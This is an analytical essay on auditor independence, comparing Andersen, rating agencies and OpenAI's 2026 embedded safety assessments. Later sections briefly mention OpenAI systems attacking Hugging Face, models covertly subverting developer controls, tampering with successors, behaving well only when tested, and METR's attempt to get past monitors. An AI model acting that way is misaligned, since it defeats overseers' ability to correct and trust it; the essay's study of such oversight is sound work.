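Evidence on offices gives the theory some support. Choi and colleagues found that American companies audited by larger offices had smaller abnormal accruals between 2000 and 2005, as one would expect if larger offices depend less on any one client. But Andersen's Houston office was one of the firm's larger ones, and *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* found that the earnings of the office's clients reflected bad news later than those of other Houston companies. If the office was lenient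 with clients much smaller than Enron, dependence on Enron's fees can't fully explain its behaviour, and it may simply have had low standards.

Australian audit reports name the partner responsible, so researchers can measure how much one client matters to one partner. In *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?*, Krishnan and Hossain (2017) measured a client's importance as its share of the fees its partner earned from listed clients. They used between 11,565 and 17,245 annual observations from 2003 to 2015, depending on the test. Partners were more likely to give important clients a going-concern opinion, and those clients had smaller abnormal accruals. When the tests included the client's importance to both the partner and the office, only importance to the partner had an effect on either measure.

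In one of their tests, however, which covered a small part of the sample, important clients were more likely to report profits that just met or narrowly beat a target, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. A larger share of consulting and other non-audit fees was also associated with fewer going-concern opinions and larger abnormal accruals. But Hossain's later study with Jeff Coulton and Jenny Wang, of 2,939 Australian companies from 2003 to 2017, found no harm from such fees. Like the earlier one, this study found that audit quality rose with a client's importance to the partner, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?* Coulton acknowledged that the measures of quality were noisy.

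Results from other countries are less reassuring. Krishnan and Hossain cite a British study that linked important clients to larger abnormal accruals and more corrections of published accounts. They also cite a Taiwanese study in which partners at smaller firms compromised for important clients, while partners at the largest firms did not. Chen, Li and Chi (2018), in *Client importance and audit quality*, found lower quality for important clients using confidential Chinese data on audit adjustments, which are the corrections auditors make before accounts are published. Adjustments reflect the auditor's work more directly than published accounts do, but a large client with good bookkeepers may need fewer of them.

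### Committees, regulators and courts

Differences in who oversaw the auditor help explain the conflicting results. *Client Importance and Earnings Management* (2011) measured importance by fees at the city-office level and found more manipulation of profits among important clients. The effect was stronger at companies whose audit committees fell short of best practice, and the study concluded that important clients threatened an auditor's independence only where the committee was weak. Honest companies may also choose stronger committees, so the committees may not account for the whole difference.

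Enron's audit committee was weak in this way. Its chairman had served for more than ten years and rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings. None of the other members whom Senate staff interviewed had ever done so. The committee reviewed Andersen's independence every year and never saw a problem. At a hearing, a senator asked the chairman whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management. He said no, and added that such auditors "would not last very long".

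The White House Accord also relies on a board committee to receive the auditor's report. Enron offered Andersen private meetings with directors, but Andersen never used them to raise its many concerns. This suggests that such a committee needs to speak to the auditor without management present and ask about specific disagreements, because an auditor may otherwise be reluctant to complain about the managers it works with every day.

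Changes in the law can reverse the effect of client importance. In *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* (2010), Chen, Sun and Wu compared individual auditors' decisions before and after China introduced reforms to protect investors. Auditors were less likely to issue a modified opinion, meaning anything other than a clean report on the accounts, to an important client from 1995 to 2000, but more likely to do so from 2001 to 2004. Chen, Sun and Wu concluded that the reforms had led auditors to give more weight to the consequences of a bad audit than to the income from an important client.

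A comparison over time can't rule out the effects of other changes in the Chinese economy, but a comparison between countries gives a similar result. *The influence of client importance and country-level institutions on auditor behavior*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Missouri, found that the four largest accounting firms did better audits for important clients where the law protected investors well, and worse ones where it protected them poorly. Stronger enforcement reduced the harm in countries with weak protection. The same global firms behaved differently in different countries, so their worldwide reputation was not enough to keep them strict.

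Personal liability seems to matter too. *Auditors' Organizational Form, Legal Liability, and Reporting Conservatism* examined 5,007 audits of Chinese listed companies between 2000 and 2004. Auditors in partnerships issued more modified opinions than auditors in limited liability firms, and the difference came from clients in financial distress. Auditors in partnerships have more of their own money at stake, so they have more reason to check one another's work.

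### Why an important client can get a stricter audit

Reynolds and Francis attribute their results to the greater publicity and larger lawsuits that follow a failed audit of a large client. If the resulting losses grow faster with client size than the fees do, an auditor has more reason to be strict with its biggest clients.

Andersen suffered for its failure at Enron. Chaney et al. found that in the three days after Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents in January 2002, the share prices of its other clients fell, and those of its Houston office's clients fell further. Investors apparently trusted these companies' accounts less because Andersen had audited them. That gives a client a reason to leave a disgraced auditor even if its own audit was sound.

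But few clients had left by then. Andersen's trial lawyer, Rusty Hardin, said that the firm lost 5% of its clients before the government indicted it in March and 80% afterwards, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Lawyer for a Lost Cause*. Under the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, a convicted firm could not audit public companies without a waiver, so clients had good reason to fear that Andersen would soon be unable to sign their accounts. Hardin's figures suggest that this threat to Andersen's right to practise drove away far more clients than the scandal itself, though he was defending the firm, and more clients might have left in time over its reputation alone.

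Frontier AI auditors risk bad publicity too, but they face no lawsuits like those against accountants and have no general licence to lose. In this respect they are closer to Chinese auditors before the reforms than to Australian partners today. The American and Australian findings therefore give little reason to expect AI auditors to be strict with their most important clients.

However, the threat of lawsuits may not be essential for auditors to resist pressure from important clients. Australian audit partners still seem to resist it, though they face a lower risk of lawsuits than American ones. Regulation, training and professional pride may all contribute. Non-profit AI evaluators may have plenty of professional pride, but it is less certain that a consultancy entering the market for the fees would.

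### Punishment when only a few firms remain

Andersen had received several lighter penalties before Enron collapsed. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes how the firm issued false or misleading reports on Waste Management, a "crown jewel" client, between 1992 and 1997. Andersen settled with the SEC in June 2001 for $7 million, about what Enron paid it in seven weeks, without admitting wrongdoing. It also paid $110 million to settle a lawsuit over another client, Sunbeam. The SEC suspended four Andersen partners over Waste Management, but by then the firm had promoted one of them to manage its global risks. He wrote the policy on keeping and destroying documents that later became central to the Enron case.

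This record helps explain why prosecutors charged the whole firm, despite warnings that an indictment would destroy it. Andersen asked for a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government holds off on prosecuting a company while it meets certain conditions. The Justice Department refused, and in June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed. Its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000 by the time it stopped auditing public companies.

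After Andersen collapsed, the surviving large firms effectively bought 39 of its 65 offices that had served public companies, so many of its auditors probably kept doing the same work at another firm. But companies had one fewer firm to choose from. The four survivors audited over 78% of American public companies in 2003, and 99% by sales, according to GAO, the investigative agency of Congress. Smaller firms faced serious barriers to entering this market, and a large company that already used one of the four for consulting might have few suitable auditors left. The American Antitrust Institute (2008) gave the same market shares five years later.

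In 2005 prosecutors had a strong criminal case against KPMG, one of the four. The firm admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. This time the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution. KPMG paid $456 million, accepted restrictions on its tax business and worked under an outside monitor, and in 2007 the government dropped the charge. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. KPMG's case differed from Andersen's because it did not involve a failed audit and the firm admitted guilt. Still, prosecutors had recently seen Andersen collapse after its indictment, and convicting KPMG could have reduced the four firms to three.

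Scarcity can therefore protect an auditor from punishment as well as from dismissal. A state with a handful of qualified AI auditors would be reluctant to ban one of them, especially if developers needed that auditor to meet a legal deadline. In the previous section's model, if a dishonest auditor is sure to lose its licence, the expected cost of silence for an auditor with four clients rises from 0.15 to 0.3. If the regulator would withdraw the licence only half the time, and the other clients otherwise react as before, the expected cost is 0.225.

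Regulators can avoid part of this problem by choosing penalties that leave the auditor in business, such as suspending the people responsible, appointing a monitor, or imposing a fine the firm can survive. But the fine has to be large enough to matter, and $7 million was too small for a firm that expected up to $100 million a year from a single client. Suspending individuals works better at firms that can replace them. At an evaluator with 20 staff, losing the two or three people who understand a developer's systems could close the practice almost as surely as withdrawing its licence.

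## Credit rating agencies and a few large issuers

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt, graded from AAA (the safest) down. Three agencies dominate the business. *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) puts the market shares of Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch at about 40%, 40% and 15%. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' books, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt. One reason was the photocopier, which let investors read the books without subscribing. By the 2000s issuers supplied about 90% of the agencies' revenue, according to *Seller paid Ratings* (2022).

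The agencies' worst failures came in structured debt. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The junior tranches absorbed losses first, so the senior ones could earn an AAA rating even if many of the loans were risky. About 60% of structured products were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* notes that structured debt was also Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008.

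These ratings rested on optimistic assumptions. Jeon and Lovo report that Fitch's model in 2007 assumed constantly rising house prices and would have broken down if prices fell by 2%. When the market collapsed, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches. *Seller paid Ratings* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that only 10% of the pools of asset-backed securities sold with an AAA rating between 2005 and 2007 still had that rating in 2009.

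### How concentrated the clients were

*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) uses data on 7,255 structured deals from Europe and North America between 1999 and 2011. Although the deals came from 949 issuers, the largest 5% of Moody's clients accounted for 46% of the deals it rated and, judging by average deal sizes, about 63% of their value. These large banks used the same three agencies year after year.

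Even Moody's largest client, Banco Santander, supplied only about 7% of the value of the structured debt that Moody's rated, and a smaller share of its total revenue, because Moody's also rated ordinary bonds. An AI auditor with six equal clients would get a sixth of its revenue from each, more than twice Santander's share. If Moody's favoured its important clients, an auditor could favour a client whose share of its revenue is well below the 10% or 15% limits in accounting rules.

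### A reputation with investors and another with issuers

Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, argues that a rating agency wants investors to find it credible and issuers to find it lenient. A private reputation for leniency brings issuers back to an agency whose public reputation makes its ratings valuable. The agency can build both reputations at once because issuers and investors have different information. This argument challenges the agencies' usual defence that inflated ratings would ruin their reputation with investors.

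In models of this kind, nobody knows at first what type of agency they are dealing with. Some agencies might give high ratings whatever they find, while opportunistic ones choose the rating that will bring the most profit in the long run. Issuers know how good their own securities are, but investors see only the rating and, later, whether the borrowers repay.

Suppose that half of all securities are sound and never default, while the other half are poor and default half the time. Everyone initially believes there is a 20% chance that the agency rates everything AAA and an 80% chance that it is honest. The agency then gives an AAA rating to a poor security. The issuer knows that the security is poor, so it is now certain that the agency is lenient. Investors don't know whether the security is poor, and an honest agency would have rated a sound one AAA too, so their estimate of the chance that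 the agency is lenient rises only to 33%. If the security repays, their estimate falls to 27%. A default would show investors that the agency is lenient, but a poor security defaults only half the time.

An opportunistic agency can therefore use an inflated rating to show an issuer that it is accommodating, and investors may never notice. The benefit to the agency depends on the number of issuers. If there are 100 equal issuers, the client it impresses brings 1% of its future business, compared with 25% if there are four. The damage to its public reputation is the same in both cases, since investors react to the default, not the number of issuers. Frenkel concludes that agencies may inflate ratings where issuers are few, and that this can explain why ratings of structured debt were inflated.

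The inflation has a limit. If investors came to believe that the agency rated everything AAA, its ratings would no longer raise a security's price, and issuers would have no reason to pay for them. Jeon and Lovo describe the result as a compromise between what issuers want and what investors want. They add that an agency that issuers already know to be truthful has more reason to be lenient, which suggests that a strict reputation may not last.

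In the general model of an auditor deciding whether to report a fault, the auditor fears losing a client. In Frenkel's argument, the agency is lenient because it hopes for more work, so the client need not threaten anything. A frontier developer usually knows more about its model than an evaluator can learn in a few weeks. If the evaluator describes a serious fault mildly, the developer can therefore tell that the evaluator is easy to work with, but the public will think the fault was minor.

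### Did important issuers get better ratings?

If an AAA rating meant the same for every issuer, investors should have accepted about the same return on similar AAA securities. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2012) examined whether the size of the issuer affected the price of mortgage-backed securities. According to Efing and Hau's summary, investors demanded higher yields on securities from issuers with a large market share. This suggests that investors did not fully trust the ratings, and it fits the idea that they suspected the agencies of favouring big clients and wanted compensation for the risk. But large issuers may have differed in other ways that worried investors, so the evidence for favouritism is indirect.

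Efing and Hau compared ratings by converting each grade into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for it, then averaging this over all the tranches of a deal. They also measured how much structured debt the issuer had given the agency to rate in the 12 months around the deal. For 672 deals, covering 1,404 deal-agency pairs, they had data on late payments, cash reserves and insurance as well.

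The method's main strength is that it compares how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more structured finance business than it gave Fitch. If the bank's deals were safer than other banks', both agencies should have rated them well, but if S&P was favoring a valuable client, its ratings should have been better than Fitch's.

Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. An increase of one standard deviation, or about four times as much business, went with a 41% reduction in the interest that the ratings implied. For a typical deal, this was 0.04 percentage points. On the average deal of $2.08 billion, that would save the issuer about $830,000 a year if investors took the ratings at face value.

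Agencies favoured their biggest clients most on complex deals, where favouritism was hardest to detect. Efing and Hau estimate that the link between business and ratings was about three times as strong for a deal with ten tranches as for one with four. It was also 2.7 times as strong in the boom years from 2004 to 2006 as in the years before, which fits the theory that agencies worry less about their reputation when few borrowers default.

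A simpler comparison of each agency's largest clients with all its clients supports the same conclusion. In the table, a smaller share below AAA means a more generous rating. Late loans are those at least 90 days overdue about nine months after the sale.

| Agency | Share of deal below AAA, all clients | Share below AAA, top 5% of clients | Late loans, all clients | Late loans, top 5% of clients |
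|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33% | 25% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| S&P | 35% | 27% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Fitch | 24% | 17% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The rating agencies' largest clients got AAA ratings on a larger share of each deal, even though more of their loans were late. Their deals also had less insurance, so extra insurance doesn't explain the larger AAA share.

Nearly all of the 672 deals were European, so the study provides little direct evidence about American subprime mortgages. Efing and Hau found a similar link, about four-fifths as strong, in a larger sample of 4,337 deals, but most of those lacked some risk data. The link could also arise without favouritism, if banks send more work to agencies whose methods already suit their deals.

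In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker studied a case in which a rating agency clearly lost business before it eased its standards. After a procedural mistake, S&P lost access to a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial mortgages. It then eased its standards compared with other agencies, and issuers began to hire it for more deals again, though not as many as before. An AI evaluator that a developer had shut out could be tempted to do the same. The other developers might not object, because they would see only a slightly more lenient evaluator.

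At S&P, the staff responsible for commercial relationships had a say in how the agency rated debt. In a lawsuit against the agency, the U.S. Justice Department quoted a July 2004 memorandum about the criteria for rating structured debt. According to the passage that Efing and Hau reproduce, these staff, called "Client Value Managers", should take part in discussing those criteria. An evaluator can avoid this problem by separating the people who negotiate contracts and access from the people who write the findings, but in an organisation of 20 they may be the same people.

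### Choosing among agencies

Issuers could also get inflated ratings from agencies that did not favour them, through what economists call rating shopping. Jeon and Lovo quote the law professor John Coffee, who described the practice to Congress. An agency charged one fee to explain its model and indicate the likely rating, and a second to deliver the rating if the client wanted to go ahead. A client that disliked the indicated rating could try another agency, and investors would never hear about the rating it had turned down.

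Suppose three honest agencies each make random errors, so that a rating is equally likely to be one grade too low, correct, or one grade too high. A single rating is right on average. But if the issuer asks all three and publishes only the highest rating, it has a 70% chance of being one grade too high. Honest agencies disagree more about more complex securities, so issuers gain more by shopping for ratings on them.

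The evidence suggests that rating shopping happened but was not typical. Benmelech and Dlugosz, whose work Jeon and Lovo review, found that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with one rating than tranches with several, as one would expect if some issuers had hidden less favourable opinions. But more than 80% of the tranches had ratings from two or three agencies.

Clients can shop for a lenient auditor, so it is doubtful that more auditors would improve audits. Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher and less informative ratings when Fitch became a serious competitor. However, Doherty and colleagues found that when S&P began rating insurers, a market A. M. Best had previously had to itself, it used stricter standards than Best. Jeon and Lovo think both effects are possible, because a newcomer can win clients either by being lenient or by offering a rating that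 means more than the existing one.

A frontier developer can shop for a favorable evaluation in much the same way, by sounding out several evaluators or by giving the least critical report the most space in its system card. The scarcity of evaluators limits this for now. As the field grows, it would help if developers had to disclose every evaluation they commissioned, including those they stopped early.

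Congress considered a stronger remedy for structured debt in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the financial crisis. The Act required the SEC to study a system in which a board would assign an agency to give each deal its first rating, and to set one up unless it found a better alternative. The issuer would still pay for the rating. Jeon and Lovo expected this system to reduce the conflict of interest over the first rating, but warned that issuers could keep shopping for additional ones.

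### The refusal of July 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act also tried to make the agencies liable for their ratings. Before an issuer sells securities to the American public, it files a registration statement, and investors can sue over false statements in it under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Experts whose work the issuer quotes, such as accountants, must give their consent and share the liability. SEC Rule 436(g) had exempted the rating agencies. Dodd-Frank repealed the rule, and from 22 July 2010 an issuer generally needed an agency's consent to include its rating in a registration statement.

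The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in offering documents. Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds could leave the ratings out. Issuers of asset-backed securities couldn't, because their deals needed a rating to go ahead and SEC rules required them to disclose any rating on which the sale depended.

S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, immediately withdrew their ratings from public offering documents, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. Ford's finance company reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans on 21 July, and another issuer also withdrew a planned sale.

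The SEC gave way the next day, when its staff promised in a letter to Ford Credit not to object if issuers of asset-backed securities left out the ratings for the next six months. Meredith Cross, the official in charge, announced the relief in her *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010). The law firm Seward & Kissel noted that the SEC based its position on the agencies' refusal. Ford went ahead, and on 27 July it gave investors the expected ratings in a separate filing, Ford Credit's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2010), without exposing the agencies to the new liability.

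SEC staff extended the exemption indefinitely on 23 November, as Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter* explains. It was still in force more than 11 years later. Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other campaigners asked the SEC to reverse it, arguing that its staff had contradicted both the wording of Dodd-Frank and the intent of Congress.

The agencies had good reason to refuse. An agency typically charges 0.04% to 0.05% of a corporate bond's value to rate it, so it would earn about $500,000 from a deal the size of Ford's, while investors could in theory lose the whole $1.08 billion. Each agency faced the same poor bargain, so they didn't need to conspire, and once all of them had refused, an issuer had no one else to ask.

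Congress had also made it easy for the agencies to refuse, because they faced the liability only if they consented, and they could withhold consent and go on selling ratings. If the law had attached liability to every rating sold, they could have escaped it only by leaving a business that earned Moody's $1.78 billion in 2007. Nobody can be sure what the agencies would have done if the SEC had held out for a month. But asset-backed lending was an important source of credit in a weak economy, and the agencies could wait longer than the SEC.

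A state that made AI auditors liable could end up in the same position. Suppose Illinois added to its audit requirement a duty for auditors to pay for damage from faults they missed. If the few qualified evaluators declined the work, the state would have to excuse developers from the audit, accept less qualified firms or drop the liability. A non-profit like METR has much less money than Moody's to pay damages, so its threat to refuse would be even more believable. Where audits are voluntary, evaluators could withdraw without causing a crisis, because developers would release their models without an audit.

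Accounting firms accept liability under the same section of the same law, but they have had decades to build up insurance, professional standards and prices that reflect the risk. The rating agencies had one day between the signing of the Act and the start of their new liability. Their episode is not evidence that liability makes auditors careless or that it can never work. Introducing liability gradually, with a limit on damages, would give AI auditors less reason to refuse it.

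### Where AI audits differ from ratings

American regulators have relied on ratings since the 1930s. In 1936 they let national banks buy only bonds rated safe enough in at least two rating manuals, and by June 2008 ratings played a role in at least 44 SEC rules. An issuer could drop one agency, but it could seldom do without ratings altogether. Most frontier developers can still do without an audit, so an AI auditor has less protection from an angry client than Moody's had.

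The same rules also protected the agencies from the consequences of bad work. The law scholar Frank Partnoy argues that they were selling "regulatory licences", meaning that a high rating was valuable because it let regulated investors buy the debt, whether or not anyone believed the rating. Some evidence supports this. After the SEC recognised DBRS in 2003, yields changed on the bonds that DBRS rated, most of all near the line between grades that regulators treated differently. The large agencies also stayed powerful after the crisis destroyed much of their reputation.

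An AI auditor can't yet sell a licence of this kind. Its report helps a developer only if customers, governments or the public believe it, so the auditor has a stronger reason to protect its reputation. A legal duty to have an audit would make the auditor harder to dismiss, but it would also create demand from developers who need a signature and don't care whether anyone trusts it. Illinois could reduce that danger by withdrawing recognition from auditors who do poor work, if enough others remain.

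Rating agencies and AI auditors both depend on the client for information. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2013) model an issuer that can manipulate what the agency sees. In their model, closer checking sometimes leads to more manipulation, because a security that passes a strict check is worth more. The agency may then do better not to check at all, even if checking costs nothing. A developer could similarly prepare a model for the evaluator's tests without making it safer. Independent access to training records and earlier versions of the model would make this harder to hide, but adding tests the developer knows in advance might not.

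Errors in AI audits are harder to expose than errors in credit ratings. A default is a public event with a date, and a few years of defaults will show whether AAA securities were safe. Elamin (2012) argues in *Believe Only What You See* that agencies did well with ordinary bonds and badly with structured debt because ratings of structured debt were harder to verify. Claims in AI audits also vary in how easily they can be verified. If an auditor says that a model's safeguards are strong, any skilled user can try to break them on the day of release. A claim that the developer's internal controls work, or that the model would not help to cause a rare catastrophe, may go untested until the developer has replaced the model. A few years without incidents would therefore reveal little about how strict the auditors had been, just as low defaults from 2004 to 2006 revealed little about the ratings.

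## OpenAI and its four outside assessors

The four outside assessors that OpenAI admitted in November 2026 depend on it mainly for access, whereas Andersen and the rating agencies depended on their largest clients for fees. At least one of the four takes no payment. The assessors are allowed to describe the terms of their agreements publicly, so outsiders know more about these agreements than about most contracts in this market. Within three weeks, one of the assessors was arguing publicly with OpenAI about how much it would be allowed to see.

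### From the pledge to the agreements

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and details of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems had alarmed the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. The principles include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

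Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, concluded that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's last version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do its worst damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

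A day later, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo had settled for less than it asked for in September. It said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo titled its own announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

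Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord is much easier to satisfy than the pledge because it calls for an external auditor without specifying how much the auditor may see. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

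It still improved on OpenAI's earlier practice. In 2025 the company said that outside testers needed its approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model, and that it had the final say over its system cards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

### What each assessor examines

The four assessments have different subjects, though all of them concern alignment or the safeguards that should catch a misaligned model.

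| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run |
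| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs, and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | On-site work by its researchers, using Goodfire's own analysis platform |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months and to publish two reports. It is to assess four claims by OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The first report is to cover training and the second everything else.

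METR's assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR may set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a further assessment of the monitors, which METR tried to get past in an earlier exercise.

METR's scope is also narrow, but both sides agreed to that, and "our largest frontier RL run" refers to a single run that both can identify. Apollo agreed to "selected" models and "relevant" data, which left open who would select the models and which data was relevant. A short list of specific items may therefore protect an assessor better than a longer list of vague ones.

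Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. According to the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to monitor training and fix problems, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about them.

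### Who controls the work

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an assessor's terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask to see more than the agreement covers, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it.

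Those conditions leave OpenAI with a good deal of control over an assessor it doesn't pay. Screening staff is reasonable when they will handle trade secrets, but a company could also use that power to keep out a known critic, much as Enron got Andersen to remove Carl Bass. Free computing can also become a means of control if the company is slow to supply it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

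Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives the text in advance and may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms are similar but also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, so a reader may learn that Apollo found a weakness without being able to judge how serious it is. Both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

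METR had already worked under a comparable limit. Each developer participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* first received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

A second, probably more serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. If Apollo is right that some of the gravest risks arise before release, the public report will leave out the models that matter most. Transluce can use released models to write about the tests' general quality, which is useful, but readers won't learn whether the tests failed on a more capable model.

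The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. This is better than the arrangement at Enron, because the committee gets every result and Transluce doesn't have to decide whether to report a bad one. The committee's members decide how to respond, and the public may never learn what they decide.

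OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also contains protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually delay a move from one employer to the other. They would help here because an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI soon has a reason to be agreeable.

### Talking to employees

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her reading, only two of the four assessors could talk to OpenAI's staff, and none could read their Slack messages.

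Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

That procedure is called attestation. If an engineer tells Apollo, for example, that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either find independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm the fact formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it still can't publish what the engineer said.

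Asking for attestation is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a formal statement puts the company on record, where a false answer could embarrass it later. But OpenAI can also infer from the request that somebody talked, and with a short list of approved employees, it might not be hard to guess who.

Employees had a recent reason to worry about that, because by late October OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. But two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, as Roose and Newton (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*.

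Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule because an evaluator seemed to need the information, and a company might enforce the rule strictly because the information was awkward. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated other breaches. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who remember them will probably be more careful with assessors, even those OpenAI has invited in.

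OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR a few weeks after the dismissals. Perhaps it blamed only its own employees, or perhaps it had few alternatives to METR with comparable skill and standing. If the second explanation is right, the shortage of comparable evaluators protected METR but not the people accused of talking to it.

### The December dispute

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen also said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar,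 the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale said that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, and that the November terms were already less than Altman had promised in September. It judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes adds that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The talks were continuing when Faisal's article appeared on 5 December.

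The wording of the November announcement partly supports each side. OpenAI promised models and checkpoints in the plural, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, which is hard to reconcile with one part of one model's training. But it called them "selected" and promised them for "the first stage" of the assessment, and Chen spoke of "initial" access. OpenAI may always have meant to start small and widen access later.

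Even so, a scope as narrow as Meinke described would leave Apollo unable to answer most of its questions. Records from part of one training run could help show whether that part rewarded subversion. They would reveal little about whether models had misbehaved during internal use, Apollo's third question, and nothing about models trained differently.

An inconclusive report would suit OpenAI better than a damning one. It would contain no adverse finding, and OpenAI could still tell the White House that it had given an outside assessor access. That doesn't prove OpenAI wants such a result. The company also has other reasons to be cautious, because records of how it trains its models are among its most valuable secrets and the people reading them may also work for competitors. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists evaluations for Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI.

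### Why the timing matters

If OpenAI had offered Apollo one part of one model's training in October, Apollo could have refused and assigned its staff to other work. By December, Apollo had signed, announced the project and committed six people, or 30% to 40% of its staff by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. That left Apollo exposed to hold-up, like the owner of the printing press in Klein and colleagues' example.

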